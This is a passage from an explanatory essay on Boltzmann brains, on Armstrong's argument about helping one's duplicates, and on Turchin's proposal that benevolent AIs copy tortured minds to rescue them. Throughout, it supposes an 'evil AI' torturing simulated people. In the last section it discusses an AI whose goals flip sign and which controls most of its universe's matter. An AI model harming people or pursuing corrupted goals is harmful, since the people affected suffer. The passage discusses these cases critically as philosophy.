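There is no urgency in any case. Carroll estimates that the chance of even one Boltzmann brain forming in the visible universe, over a period as long as its present age, is practically zero. Page's higher estimate for vacuum brains gives the same result. Waiting a trillion years would therefore risk almost no suffering from these brains, and by then people might know whether they exist and whether anything could be done about them. The universe may also end without intervention. Davenport and Olum report that Page took the absence of Boltzmann brains as a sign that it will last less than 20 billion years.

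### Whether your happiness helps your duplicates

A brain that happens to be in exactly the same state as yours must be happy whenever you are. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues that you still can't help such chance duplicates by being happy yourself.

Suppose that 100 randomly formed brains match yours up to this moment, and that in the next moment 50 of them will be happy and 50 sad. If you cheer yourself up, only the 50 happy ones still match you. You have changed which brains count as your duplicates, but 50 are still sad.

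Armstrong compares this to a letter from someone who can predict your behaviour perfectly and only sends letters that are true. The letter says that your house has termites if and only if you will refuse to pay £1,000. People who would pay receive the letter when they have no termites, and people who would refuse receive it when they do. Your policy therefore affects when you receive the letter but not whether you have termites, even though paying seems to guarantee that you have none.

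The argument does not apply to copies that last long enough to make decisions and live with the results. If an exact copy of you in another galaxy reasons as you do, it will make the same decision you make. If deciding to cheer up really makes the copy happier, then anyone who cares about total happiness has a reason to choose well for both of you. Turchin's Bobs can cooperate for this reason, because each is an ordinary person who thinks the matter over and then runs a generator. A brain that vanishes after a tenth of a second cannot carry out a decision, and its next state may have nothing to do with what it decided.

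### Rescuing people by copying them

Turchin proposes that benevolent AIs could rescue people from torment in places the AIs cannot reach, including the past and other universes. He aims to show that suffering risks are curable in theory, so that nobody has to despair or give up on technology because of them.

Suppose an evil AI in a distant universe is torturing Alice in a simulation. A benevolent AI elsewhere creates 1,000 copies of her next moment, each of which remembers the pain but is no longer in it. Alice now has 1,001 possible next moments, only one of which is in the evil AI's simulation. If she treats each as equally likely to be hers, she should expect about a 99.9% chance of escape. The benevolent AI then gives each copy a life in which any remaining pain quickly fades and she becomes happier and happier. Meanwhile, the evil AI creates another moment of torture for the Alice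 it still has, and the benevolent AI repeats the procedure for her.

Turchin's proposal assumes a view of identity in which Alice's next moment is any moment that remembers the present one, even if nothing physically connects them. It also assumes that Alice's chance of finding herself in a given next moment depends only on the number of copies, or more generally on their measure. The method can help people who suffered in the past only if simulated minds have as much measure as biological ones. Turchin recognises that other theories would give different results, but thinks a sufferer could still reasonably give the method a 10% to 50% chance of working.

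This would require enormous resources. If the AI made 1,000 copies for every two seconds of torture, it would have to create 43.2 million new lives for each day of torture. Turchin suggests making only one copy each time, since Alice's chance of still being in the original simulation would still fall to 1 in 1,024 after ten steps. The AI could also ignore pain below an unbearable level and later merge some of the rescued lives.

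But the AI cannot tell who is suffering in universes it cannot observe, so it has to rescue every person who could be suffering. Turchin earlier estimated that there are about 10 to the power of 10 billion possible human minds, so he proposes that benevolent AIs across many universes share the work by choosing minds at random. They would also have to outnumber the evil AIs, which could use the same method to steal people back. Turchin concedes that this might take almost all the resources of the observable universe and could prevent alien civilisations from ever arising.

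An early version of the proposal copied Alice while she was still in pain. Turchin accepted the objection that this would multiply the suffering by about 1,000, and changed the method so that the copies start one moment later, when the pain has stopped. The table shows ten moments of torture, each with one unit of suffering. The last column assumes that each copy feels 0.1% of the pain while it fades.

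| | No rescue | Rescue, no pain left in the copies | Rescue, 0.1% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering in the evil AI's simulation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Suffering of the copies | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **20** |
| Share of Alice's next moments that are free of torture | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The rescue prevents none of the torture, even when it works perfectly. The Alice in the evil AI's simulation feels exactly what she would have felt without it, and after ten moments she can remember ten occasions when she had a 99.9% chance of escape but didn't escape. Turchin could reply that almost all of her successors have escaped, and that survival never involves anything more than this. That may be a good answer to Alice's question about what to expect, but it doesn't address the suffering of the successor who is still being tortured. Similarly, a doctor who left one patient in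 agony and created 1,000 healthy people who remembered being that patient would not have treated anyone.

The method can also create new victims, because if no evil AI exists, the benevolent AIs will fill the universe with people who remember tortures that never happened. Turchin suggests copying the moment before the pain starts instead, which would avoid the terrible memories. But this would only help people who were about to suffer, since someone who has been in pain for hours has no recent moment without it.

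The project would also be unusually dangerous if the AI's goals were slightly wrong. Turchin thinks that an evil AI might arise when a plus sign becomes a minus sign in the goals of a benevolent one, and notes that an evil AI could use almost the same machine. An AI built for this rescue would already know how to produce every possible mind in torment, and would control most of the matter in its universe. Turchin recommends that nobody make an AI carry out the plan until it is superintelligent, has proved benevolent, and can decide for itself whether the plan is good.
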